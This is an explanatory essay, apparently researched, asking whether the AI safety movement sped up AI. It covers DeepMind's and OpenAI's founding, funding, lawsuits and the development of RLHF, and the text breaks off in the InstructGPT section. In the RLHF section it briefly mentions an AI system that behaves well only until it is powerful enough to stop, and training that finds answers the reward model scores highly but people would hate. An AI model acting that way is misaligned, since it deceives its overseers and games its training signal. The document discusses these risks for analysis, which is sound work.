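# Whether the AI safety movement has on net accelerated AI development

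## What does it mean to say that a movement sped up AI?

The AI safety movement consists of the people, funders and organisations who since about 2000 have worked to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. Most of them worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do, and about the more capable systems that might follow it. Some of the same people helped to found, finance and staff Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are frontier labs, meaning companies that build the most capable general AI models of their time. People inside and outside the movement now argue over whether its members sped up the technology they wanted to make safe. The argument is hard to settle, partly because it depends on guesses about how AI would have developed without the movement,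 and partly because people mean different things by "the movement" and by "sped up".

### Who belongs to the movement

The AI safety movement had few early writers. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and later started the online forum LessWrong, where much of the early thinking about AGI took place. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the argument to general readers with his book *Superintelligence*. The *Timeline of AI safety* on the Timelines site dates the start of mainstream attention to 2014, when the book was published and the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking also took up the subject.

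A handful of donors funded the movement. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn was among the earliest. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation funded largely by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, made its first AI safety grant in 2015. Many recruits came through effective altruism, a movement with roots in Oxford whose followers try to work out where their money or careers will do the most good.

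Dylan Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, recalls attending an effective altruism conference as a journalist in 2015 and being dismayed at how much of the talk was about AI. The people Matthews met there included Chris Olah, who did AI work at Google, Amanda Askell, a doctoral student in philosophy, and Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer at PayPal. People from this small crowd ended up both inside and outside AI companies. Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, and Askell now shapes the character of its AI model, Claude. Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, which does safety research outside the big labs.

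The movement also has a campaigning wing, which wants governments to pause or stop the development of more powerful AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 protest against the AI race outside the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which another part of the movement founded.

The AI safety movement has no formal membership. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) thinks it can't be defined precisely, because what its members share is a set of worries, and adds that several people who build AI professionally probably qualify. Max Tegmark, in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, divides the community into two camps, one of which wants to race to superintelligence "safely". In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) blamed the movement as a whole for the labs.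 Readers who discussed the essay on LessWrong objected to the idea of a single movement with a single strategy. One pointed out that most of the policy groups in question want more transparency from AI companies, more safety research and the groundwork for international agreements, rather than a pause.

The answer depends on whether safety-minded lab staff count as members of the movement. If they do, the movement built a good part of the technology itself. It founded Anthropic and did much of the work that turned language models into chatbots. If they don't, its influence on the labs was limited to introductions, grants, books and career advice. But it also gets less credit, because Olah's research on the inner workings of neural networks, for example, then belongs to the companies. Either boundary is defensible, but it is wrong to count a researcher as a member for the safety papers and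 as only an employee for the products.

The wider boundary fits the history better, because many of these people gave safety as their reason for joining a lab, and others in the movement encouraged them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Musk, who co-founded the company, are harder to classify. Both spoke of the dangers of AI when they started it, but few in the movement would count either of them as a member now. It makes more sense to treat them as people the movement influenced.

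### The accusation and the reply

Much of the sharpest criticism comes from Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI. In *What just happened*, Ngo (2026) writes that the movement planned to advance alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) faster than capabilities (what the systems can do), but did roughly the reverse. Its members lent their ideas, money and reputations to companies that Ngo says were founded in the name of alignment. In a follow-up, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), he describes the same sequence at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, where researchers with "alignment" in their job descriptions first pushed for larger language models and then trained them on human feedback until they made good assistants. One result was ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into the field. Funders face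 the same criticism. Salon (2024) notes that Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, fears the race to AGI may end in extinction. On this view, the people who best understood the danger supplied what the industry was short of: belief that AGI was possible, early money, and able staff who would work on it when most academics still thought the idea silly.

Defenders of the movement answer that the industry did not need it. Google Brain, Facebook's AI researchers, the chipmaker Nvidia and hundreds of university groups were working on neural networks anyway, as one commenter on Ngo's second post points out, and they would have been in charge if there had been no safety-minded founders. Another reply, under the first post, is that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, so a poor ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress does not prove that anybody blundered. Sam Marks,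 who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how people can supervise AI on work too hard for them to check directly, accepts many of Ngo's examples. Marks also grants that alignment research makes AI easier to sell, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. But for Marks "everything hinges on" whether the research made matters worse overall, and judging that requires a careful look at the benefits. Current models could do far more damage than they do, and they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Marks thinks it far from obvious that either the limited damage or the readable reasoning would have come about without the same researchers.

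Ngo and Marks are partly addressing different questions, so a person could agree with both. Ngo's complaint is about character, and it is that people who keep producing the opposite of what they promised should not hold great power. Ngo does not claim that faster AI has been bad for the world, which would take a kind of forecasting that Ngo does not trust anyone to do. Marks wants to know whether the world is worse off. Neither says how many months earlier or later anything happened.

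The claim that it would all have happened anyway also reduces the credit the movement can take, not only the blame. In the discussion under Matthews's post, a sceptic argues that AI would have developed in much the same way without the movement, and that the movement deserves little credit because companies have their own commercial reasons to make models reliable and to understand them. If rivals would have built the chatbots anyway, they might have done much of the safety work too. A critic of the labs, commenting on Ngo's second post, describes the habit of treating one's good effects as unique and one's bad effects as inevitable as "a kind of accounting fraud". The charge is fair whenever someone does this, and it applies equally to accusers who treat the movement's bad effects as unique and its good effects as inevitable.

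### Three effects under one word

Ben Stewart, another commenter on Matthews's post, suggests that early safety efforts may have made the race among the labs "start earlier, go faster, and be more intense", but admits not having checked the history. That description covers more than one kind of harm, as the word "accelerated" usually does.

An *earlier arrival* means the world reaches a given level of AI capability sooner than it otherwise would have. If a system that can do a scientist's job appears in 2028 instead of 2031, everyone, including safety researchers, has three fewer years to prepare.

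A *fiercer race* means more competitors, or closer ones, each with less time to spend on safety. A race can become fiercer without AI arriving any sooner. The same system might be ready in the same month whether one lab has a two-year lead or three labs are within weeks of each other, but only the lab with the two-year lead could hold it back for a year of testing and still be ahead.

A *change of leader* means that a different organisation or country is ahead, whether or not the date changes. Altman argued for founding OpenAI largely on these grounds in an email to Musk, which Ngo quotes. He wrote that if nobody could stop AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first.

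A single act can delay AI milestones and still intensify competition. Suppose a safety-minded group leaves the leading lab and starts its own. The old lab loses some of its best people and slows down for a year, so the next milestone arrives later. But there are now two companies instead of one, so the race is fiercer, and if the new lab eventually overtakes the old one, the leader changes too. Someone who cares mostly about dates would say the group didn't accelerate AI, at least for that year, while someone who cares mostly about competition would say it did. Which effect does the most harm is a separate question, which formal models of technology races can help answer.

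### What would have happened otherwise

Saying that a person, grant, paper or company sped up AI means that AI developed faster than it would have without them.

Suppose a foundation worried about AI gives a small lab $10 million in January 2016. If it had refused, an investor with no interest in safety would have put in the same sum in January 2017. The lab makes an important discovery in January 2018 that it would otherwise have made in January 2019. The grant therefore moved the lab forward by a year.

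The grant may have moved AI forward by less than twelve months. If a team elsewhere was on course to make the same discovery in May 2018, the discovery would have come only four months later without the grant. This is replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing soon afterwards. In this example both the money and the discovery had a replacement, so the grant sped up the discovery by the shorter of the two delays.

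This calculation rests on assumptions that could be wrong. The other team may have been working so fast only because it had read the lab's papers or feared losing to it. Without the grant, that team might not have finished until 2020. The lab would then still have got there first, in January 2019, and the shift would be twelve months rather than four. The size of a head start can also change over time. Four months gained in 2018 could grow if the discovery attracts investors who pay for the next one. Ngo regards something close to this as the default, because things take time and work done earlier lets people do more later. The gain could also shrink to nothing if everyone then has to wait for the same new generation of chips.

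It also matters who the replacement is. Suppose the second funder was another donor from the AI safety movement. Each donor could truthfully say that refusing would have delayed the lab by only a year. Without both, though, the lab might never have opened. Ngo makes the same point about ChatGPT, arguing that the rivals who might have launched something similar were largely people who also cared about alignment and also told themselves that someone else would do it. It is reasonable for one person to consider replaceability when choosing a job, but members of the movement cannot count as one another's replacements when the whole movement is being judged.

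Commenters on Ngo's second post disagree over whether to compare the movement's record with a world in which it never existed or one in which the same people had done only safety research. The second comparison makes the movement look worse, as it would almost any group. One commenter argues that animals might be better off if some effective altruists had not left animal welfare for other causes, but that it would be odd to accuse the group of having harmed animals. A claim that the movement has *on net* accelerated AI calls for the first comparison, subtracting everything its members did to slow AI down from everything they did to speed it up.

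### Being a cause and moving the date

In the invented case, the foundation was undeniably a cause of the lab's discovery, because it wrote the cheque. But the four months are an estimate, and one honest person could put the figure at zero and another at two years. Real cases have the same structure. Ngo recounts that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Witnesses and documents can confirm or refute a story like that, but no archive can show when the founders would have found another backer.

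A person can help cause an event without changing when it happens. Ngo thinks that if two groups each push towards a bad result, and either would have brought it about alone, both are responsible. That may well be right about blame, but it doesn't help estimate how much the movement sped up AI. A long list of documented contributions should not be mistaken for such an estimate.

The public record also probably shows more of the movement's acceleration than of its restraint, because a decision not to publish usually goes unrecorded. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague on how complex AI systems behave, gave an example in reply to Ngo. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed how language models were held back by having no space to work through a problem, and what kinds of surrounding software would make them better at acting on their own. These looked like easy ways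 to increase capabilities, so the group wrote none of it up, and it got almost no credit for holding back. No one knows how much such cases would change the overall picture, since having an idea is a small part of making it work.

### How concern could become speed

Worry about AI can speed up its development in four ways. The most direct is by leading people to found labs. People who feared that someone careless would build AGI set out to build it first, with money and introductions from others who shared the fear. A new lab can produce all three effects at once.

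The movement's technical work can also speed up AI. A method that makes a model follow its user's intentions makes it more useful to paying customers, and research into how models improve helps every competitor decide where to spend. Any lab can use such results once they are public, so their main effect is likely to be on when advanced AI arrives.

Talent can matter even when the ideas are already widely known. The movement persuaded able people that AI was the most important thing they could work on, and some of them took jobs at the companies building it. How much difference that made depends on who would otherwise have filled those jobs.

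The movement's warnings could also have sped up AI, because telling investors and governments that a technology could end the world also tells them that it may be extremely powerful. Landau-Taylor's essay rests largely on the claim that they took in the message about power rather than the one about danger. This is the hardest of the four routes to trace, because founders and ministers who change course after reading a book seldom record which argument persuaded them.

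## Did fear of AI help to found DeepMind and OpenAI?

Fear of AI contributed to the founding of both companies. DeepMind's founders met a rich investor through the AI safety movement, and he seems to have backed the company largely because hardly anyone else would. Fear mattered more at OpenAI, whose founders wanted to keep advanced AI out of Google's hands and recruited scientists by promising to build it safely. The evidence is also much better for OpenAI, because Musk's lawsuit made many of the founders' emails public, whereas accounts of DeepMind's early history rely mostly on what people remembered years later.

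### DeepMind's first investors

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video game designer, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg had the clearest ties to the movement. He titled his 2008 doctoral thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*, and in a 2011 interview on LessWrong he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. According to TBPN Digest (2026), which summarises an interview with Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby, Legg and Hassabis met at a lecture on AI safety.

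Hassabis had other reasons for wanting to build AI. In an interview published by Stanford GSB (2026), Jonathan Levin describes the 2010 plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, and Hassabis replies that the broad arc of it has gone "unbelievably well". That ambition might have led him to start a company without any fear of AI. But he would still have needed investors, and in 2010 few of them took the idea seriously.

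The founders looked for money in America. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute (now MIRI), and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. The newsletter Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's biography, gives this account. In Landau-Taylor's shorter version, Thiel was a donor to the institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. The two versions are consistent with each other and with Ngo's, but all three may come from the same few people. Mallaby relied on extensive interviews with Hassabis, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* notes, and on conversations with colleagues and critics. These are good evidence of who introduced whom, but weaker evidence of what Thiel was thinking.

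Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, became DeepMind's first major investor. The New York Times reported in 2023 that its first investment was £1.4 million. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography, Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it was so contrarian, and by late 2012 he had decided against investing more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Shortform (2026), summarising another interview with Mallaby, gives much of the credit to Luke Nosek, a partner at the firm who championed the deal when most people considered AI a dead end. Neither account describes Thiel or Nosek as investing to make AI safe. Still, Thiel had been giving money to an institute whose purpose assumed that superhuman AI was possible, which probably made the pitch sound less absurd to him than to other investors.

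Tallinn is the investor who undoubtedly feared AI, but his part was smaller than critics suggest. Landau-Taylor calls him a critical early investor in DeepMind. By Tallinn's own account, his fund didn't invest in the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. He has said that he makes investments of this kind to have some influence on safety and to displace investors who don't care about it. The second reason assumes that DeepMind would have raised the money elsewhere. If so, Tallinn's investment did little to speed it up.

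The LessWrong *Book review* reports that DeepMind then became uncomfortably short of money and that one of its founders disliked spending time on investors. Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google but sold DeepMind to it in 2014, for a reported £400 million. As a condition of the deal, Google promised that it would not use the technology for weapons and that an independent committee would oversee the deployment of AGI, according to TBPN Digest. Google never publicly named the members of an ethics board, and Mallaby acknowledges that Hassabis has since not fully kept the military commitment. Google got one of the best AI research groups in the world and could give it far more computing power than Thiel or Tallinn would have paid for.

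### Would DeepMind have existed anyway?

Large technology companies were turning to neural networks at the same time, for reasons unrelated to the movement. Google started Google Brain, its own neural network group, in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest by such a large margin that much of the field switched to neural networks. Google bought their small company the next year, and Facebook opened an AI lab under Yann LeCun in December 2013. Without DeepMind, Google and Facebook would still have been competing for the same researchers.

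Unlike these labs, DeepMind openly aimed at AGI from the start, which made it hard to fund in 2010. Thiel's change of mind gives a rough idea of how long that difficulty lasted. If a contrarian investor like him found DeepMind too mainstream by late 2012, a more ordinary investor might have been willing to back it by then. So if Founders Fund had turned the founders down, they could have lost about two years. The delay could have been longer, since the LessWrong reviewer finds it bizarre that anyone could have considered AI too mainstream in 2012. But another rich technologist open to odd ideas might have funded them as early as 2011. The founders might also have taken jobs at Google or stayed in universities instead of waiting, in which case DeepMind would never have existed.

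Delaying DeepMind by two years would have delayed AI by less than that. Hassabis describes AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, as maybe the start of the modern AI era, but as DeepMind's founder he is not a neutral judge. Today's language models descend more directly from the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. The LessWrong *Book review* adds that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much could be gained by making models larger, and fell behind for a while. DeepMind's research did advance the field, particularly in systems that learn by trial and error. But its largest effect on the speed of AI may have come from alarming Elon Musk, who went on to co-found OpenAI.

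### How the fear reached Musk and Altman

Musk got at least some of his fear of AI from Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind. The two met at a conference in 2012, and *The control key* (2023) describes Hassabis's later visit to Musk's rocket factory. Musk explained that a colony on Mars could preserve human consciousness if Earth suffered a war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. DeepMind had itself started through the AI safety movement, and Musk went on to fund OpenAI, its first serious rival.

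Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, a few months after Google bought DeepMind. The book argues that a machine far more intelligent than people could be impossible to control, and that whoever built the first one might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. That August, Musk recommended it on Twitter and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, praised the book on his blog in early 2015. He also argued there, much as Bostrom had, that a superhuman machine need not be evil to kill everyone and would more probably do so while pursuing some other goal (*OpenAI #16* reproduces the passage). Neither man yet had an AI company to promote, so their statements are fairly good evidence that the book impressed them. Musk had already been worried about AI since 2012 at the latest.

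In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and Tallinn had helped to found, brought AI researchers and safety advocates together at a conference in Puerto Rico. Landau-Taylor considers the conference the immediate inspiration for OpenAI. He points out that Musk and Sutskever both signed an open letter on AI safety there, and that both were among OpenAI's founders within a year. The timing suggests a link, but Altman and Musk don't mention the conference in the emails with which they started the project in May and June. The conference's best documented result was the $10 million that Musk gave the institute in January for grants on AI safety research.

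Musk gave a simpler explanation in court, where he testified that OpenAI exists because of a conversation he had with Larry Page in 2015 (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). By his account, Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, and when Musk objected that he wasn't taking the risks seriously, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk was a plaintiff trying to show that he had founded a charity for good reasons, and he was recalling events from eleven years earlier. But emails from the time do confirm that the founders were thinking a lot about Google.

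### What the founders wrote to each other

On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk about getting to AI before Google. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator and thought it could attract many of the fifty best people in the field. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the staff would earn what they might at a successful startup. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

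The premises of this email came largely from the movement, but the plan did not follow from them. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued that AGI was possible and could be catastrophic. To conclude that one should hurry to build it, Altman also had to assume that nobody could prevent it, and he gave that question one sentence. If governments or researchers could have slowed AI down, even by a few years, adding a competitor was a strange way to reduce the danger.

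By late June there was a more detailed plan, in which the lab would try to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Altman proposed five people to govern the lab: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Moskovitz and himself. Moskovitz's foundation was about to become the AI safety movement's largest funder. Musk agreed to everything. In November Altman added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might endanger humanity.

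Musk also wanted the lab to look well funded. When Brockman, who had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, drafted an announcement of $100 million in funding, Musk replied that this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to announce $1 billion. He promised to cover whatever others didn't provide, and eventually gave about $38 million.

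OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015, and the day's emails are mostly about hiring. Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the new staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever, who was to be the lab's leading scientist, had firmly agreed to join. Altman replied within about an hour that Sutskever had just committed. He added that the new staff felt great and were saying that DeepMind, whatever it offered, did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

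Ten weeks later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that OpenAI would get "whipped" unless it hired the best people in the world. He thought a DeepMind win would be very bad news, because he believed its philosophy was to have one mind rule the world. Fear had made Musk, at least, want to win, and he saw no conflict between the two.

Some people who worried about AI almost immediately objected to OpenAI's plan to share its research, so it would be unfair to say the whole movement wanted OpenAI. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name does not appear in the released emails warned Musk that giving AI research away could increase the danger, and sent him an essay from the blog Slate Star Codex arguing this. Sutskever replied to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was useful for recruitment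 for the time being.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after losing a struggle for control of it, and later started a rival, xAI. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity by turning it into a business. According to Fortune (2026), the case raised the questions of whether the founders' communications with Musk had created a charitable trust and, if so, whether the founders had broken it. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had filed too late, so they never had to decide those questions. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims.

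Some of the testimony helps explain why the founders started OpenAI, though the ruling doesn't, because it was about a deadline. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Altman said the founders didn't think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions. Altman recalled his co-founders asking Musk what would happen if he controlled OpenAI and then died. He remembered Musk answering that control should perhaps pass to Musk's children. Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive".

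Altman had an incentive to present himself in court as distrustful of concentrated power, but Musk had expressed a similar worry long before the lawsuit. In April 2016, after his aide Sam Teller forwarded him a query from The New York Times, Musk wrote to Teller that the power of AI should be widely distributed, out of the control of any single company or person, and that this was why he and the others had created OpenAI. The founders feared both extinction and monopoly from the beginning, and they seldom separated the two fears.

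### Open Philanthropy's grant

The movement's institutions put money into OpenAI only after it was running. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from having a say in OpenAI's approach to safety through the partnership, with less coming from the money itself. Landau-Taylor points out that Dario Amodei, a leading OpenAI researcher, was Karnofsky's roommate, and that Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela.

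Open Philanthropy's grant was large for a nonprofit and not far below what Musk gave in total, but it was small compared with what companies were willing to offer. In September 2016, about sixteen months after Altman and Musk first discussed the idea for OpenAI, Altman told Musk that Microsoft had proposed $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. The $50 million discount was larger than the whole grant. OpenAI could probably have replaced Open Philanthropy's money, though perhaps on worse terms.

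The board seat that the movement had bought for $30 million did little to restrain OpenAI. It gave the movement one real chance to change who ran the company, and the attempt failed. When Altman set up a profit-making company under the nonprofit, Karnofsky objected that the deal badly undervalued the nonprofit. *OpenAI #16* repeats The New Yorker's report that, according to notes from the time, Karnofsky voted against the change but the minutes recorded an abstention. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. The change went through. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked for him at Open Philanthropy, took the seat. In 2023 Toner and other directors dismissed Altman, citing what she described in testimony as a pattern of behaviour concerning his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat.

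### Page Hedley's proposal

Safety-minded employees also tried to change OpenAI from within. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) points out that Amodei had been debating the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky since 2013. By July 2017 he worried that companies would race one another and neglect safety, and he hoped that they could be brought to cooperate. OpenAI's safety team then consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join.

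That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's adviser on policy and ethics. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz told the story in an April 2026 New Yorker article, which Alexander quotes. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avoid a catastrophic arms race, suggesting that OpenAI might build a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley remembers that Brockman could not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

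Brockman then reportedly proposed nearly the opposite, that OpenAI play world powers such as China and Russia against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war. According to Hedley, quoted in Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, the reasoning was that it had worked for nuclear weapons, so why not for AI? Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the aim as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would feel it was dangerous not to pay. Executives discussed the idea with at least one potential donor but dropped it after several employees talked about quitting.

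OpenAI called this description of the discussions "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, and Brockman maintains that he wasn't serious. The New Yorker's account of the bidding plan draws on several participants and documents from the time, so the plan is hard to dismiss as a joke. The account of Brockman's reaction to the coalition proposal rests mainly on Hedley's memory.

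If Hedley's account is right, OpenAI's president responded to a plan for avoiding a race by asking how to win it, less than two years after OpenAI launched with a promise to put humanity first. The safety-minded staff could not get the coalition they wanted, but they could stop the bidding war because the company needed them and they were prepared to leave. Hedley thought Altman was more concerned about losing staff than about the danger of a war between great powers.

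### Would OpenAI have existed without the fear?

Altman and Brockman might well have started an AI company anyway. Altman had money and contacts and was eager to take on ambitious projects, and Brockman has written that he already had AI in mind when he left Stripe in 2015. But they lacked scientists. Neither was an AI researcher, and the researchers they wanted had excellent jobs.

According to the emails, OpenAI offered its founding team $275,000 a year plus a small stake in Y Combinator. Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year, and was paying another candidate $800,000. Google was paying a third, Ian Goodfellow, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. The comparison is rough because nobody knew what the Y Combinator stake would be worth, but OpenAI was clearly asking some people to give up a lot of money. Altman told early recruits that the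 lab would remain a pure nonprofit, and *OpenAI #16* concludes from The New Yorker's reporting that being the good guys was a key selling point, perhaps the main one, for Sutskever among others. An ordinary startup could have offered shares instead, but it would still have been competing for people against Google and Facebook with much less money, and without giving anyone a reason to prefer it.

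Critics of Altman suspect that he talked about safety because it was useful to him, and *OpenAI #16* allows that he may have followed his incentives all along. But his sincerity matters little to the question of speed. If he was sincere, fear of AI led him to start OpenAI, and even if he wasn't, that fear, or at least the wish to work somewhere that took it seriously, helped him recruit researchers. His pitch could only attract people who already found the danger plausible, and the AI safety movement had spent years persuading people that it was.

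The movement's influence is harder to separate from dislike of Google. Many people object to one company owning an important technology, whether or not they have heard of Bostrom, and a rival lab could plausibly have been founded purely to prevent a monopoly. In 2015, however, few people outside the movement and DeepMind thought AGI was close enough to be worth monopolising. The clearest case is Musk, who feared what Page and DeepMind would do with a superhuman machine and, without that fear, had no obvious reason to give $38 million to a nonprofit lab.

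The safety motive may also have held OpenAI back at first. It led the founders to choose a nonprofit, and Roytburg notes that by 2017 they had realised advanced AI would cost more than a nonprofit could raise. A commercial lab could have gone to investors in 2015 and might have bought more computers sooner. However, Sutskever wrote to Musk in February 2016 that a lack of key ideas was holding AI back, that these ideas came from top people, and that massive clusters of computers played a less important role. If he was right about that period, a nonprofit with Sutskever was better placed than a richer company without him.

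This evidence doesn't establish when someone else would have founded a similar lab. Without OpenAI, Sutskever would most likely have stayed at Google, and the others would most likely have gone to Google, Facebook or DeepMind. They would have kept doing AI research there, so OpenAI at first moved talent between labs more than it added talent to the field. Its immediate effect was to increase competition. DeepMind made counteroffers, OpenAI raised its salaries, and two groups that each claimed to be worried about AGI began to treat each other as opponents. If DeepMind had not existed, or had stayed independent of Google, Musk and Altman would have lacked their main argument for starting OpenAI.

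The later launch of ChatGPT suggests that an extra competitor could also change when AI products are released. Google had its own language technology but was cautious about releasing it. According to TBPN Digest, OpenAI launched first and forced Google to act. Hassabis admitted to Mallaby that the public had proved far more tolerant of tools that make things up than Google had expected. ChatGPT depended on a training method that safety researchers had helped to develop.

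## Did training on human feedback make AI assistants commercially viable?

Training on human feedback helped turn language models into assistants that ordinary people wanted to use, and safety researchers did much of the work that made the method practical. But ChatGPT had other advantages, and simpler training methods might have produced something nearly as popular.

### How the method works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in text from a huge number of web pages. At this stage, it may answer a question or respond with five more, like those on a school worksheet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains it further to give answers that people rate highly.

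The model first writes several answers to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the reward model predicts that people will choose A with probability

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted chance that a person will choose one answer over another depends only on the gap between the answers' scores. Two answers with equal scores should each be chosen half the time, while an answer one point ahead should be chosen 73% of the time, and one three points ahead 95%. Chess ratings work similarly. Training adjusts the reward model to give the highest possible probability to the choices people made.

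The language model then practises against the reward model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a few thousand human judgements can guide a very large amount of practice. The danger is that the reward model is only a guess about what people like, and enough practice will turn up answers that score well and that people would hate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty when the model drifts from its original behaviour:

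adjusted score = r(A) − β × log(new probability of A / original probability of A)

The number β sets how strict the penalty is. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was at the start, the answer loses about 2.3β points.

### Why safety researchers wanted it

Paul Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015, before joining OpenAI. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to take the actions they rated highly. He did not expect the basic version to be enough for very capable systems, because people can't reliably judge work they don't understand, and a system might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop doing so.

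Possible remedies included debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. But these remedies also required a machine to learn from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most researchers Christiano talked to thought that would cost too much. He wanted to show that it was affordable so that people would start working on the harder problems.

Dario Amodei, then Paul Christiano's manager, persuaded him to use feedback from real people instead of simulated feedback. They worked with Jan Leike and Shane Legg at DeepMind, although OpenAI and DeepMind were by then competing for staff. Their 2017 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in explaining why machines should learn what people actually want. It also notes that nobody knew how to write a numerical goal for jobs like cleaning a table or scrambling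 an egg, and that solving this would greatly expand what reinforcement learning could do. So the researchers had both safety and usefulness in mind from the start.

The experiments in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which usually took them three to five seconds. The program being trained had no access to the task's real score. On eight robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning, which did use the score. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the program made substantial progress in most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert. In the driving game Enduro, it beat a standard program trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded it for any progress towards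 passing another car.

The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. Human judgement was no longer too expensive to use in training. For an Atari game, they estimated about $36 of human labour at the American minimum wage and $25 of computing.

Other computer scientists had been training programs on human ratings for years, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged. Their contribution was to make the approach work with large neural networks. Given the earlier work, someone else would probably have done the same eventually, but it's unclear when.

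Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, wanted to use the method on language models and then work on debate. Christiano had already tried an early version on a language model with help from his colleague Alec Radford, but the results weren't good enough to pursue. Irving's team finished its first language project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Leike, who had moved there from DeepMind, replaced him as head of the team.

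### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The project belonged to OpenAI's alignment team, and Christiano, Leike and Amanda Askell were among the paper's authors. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them using about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised training. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to build a reward model. Finally, the team trained GPT-3 further on 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers.

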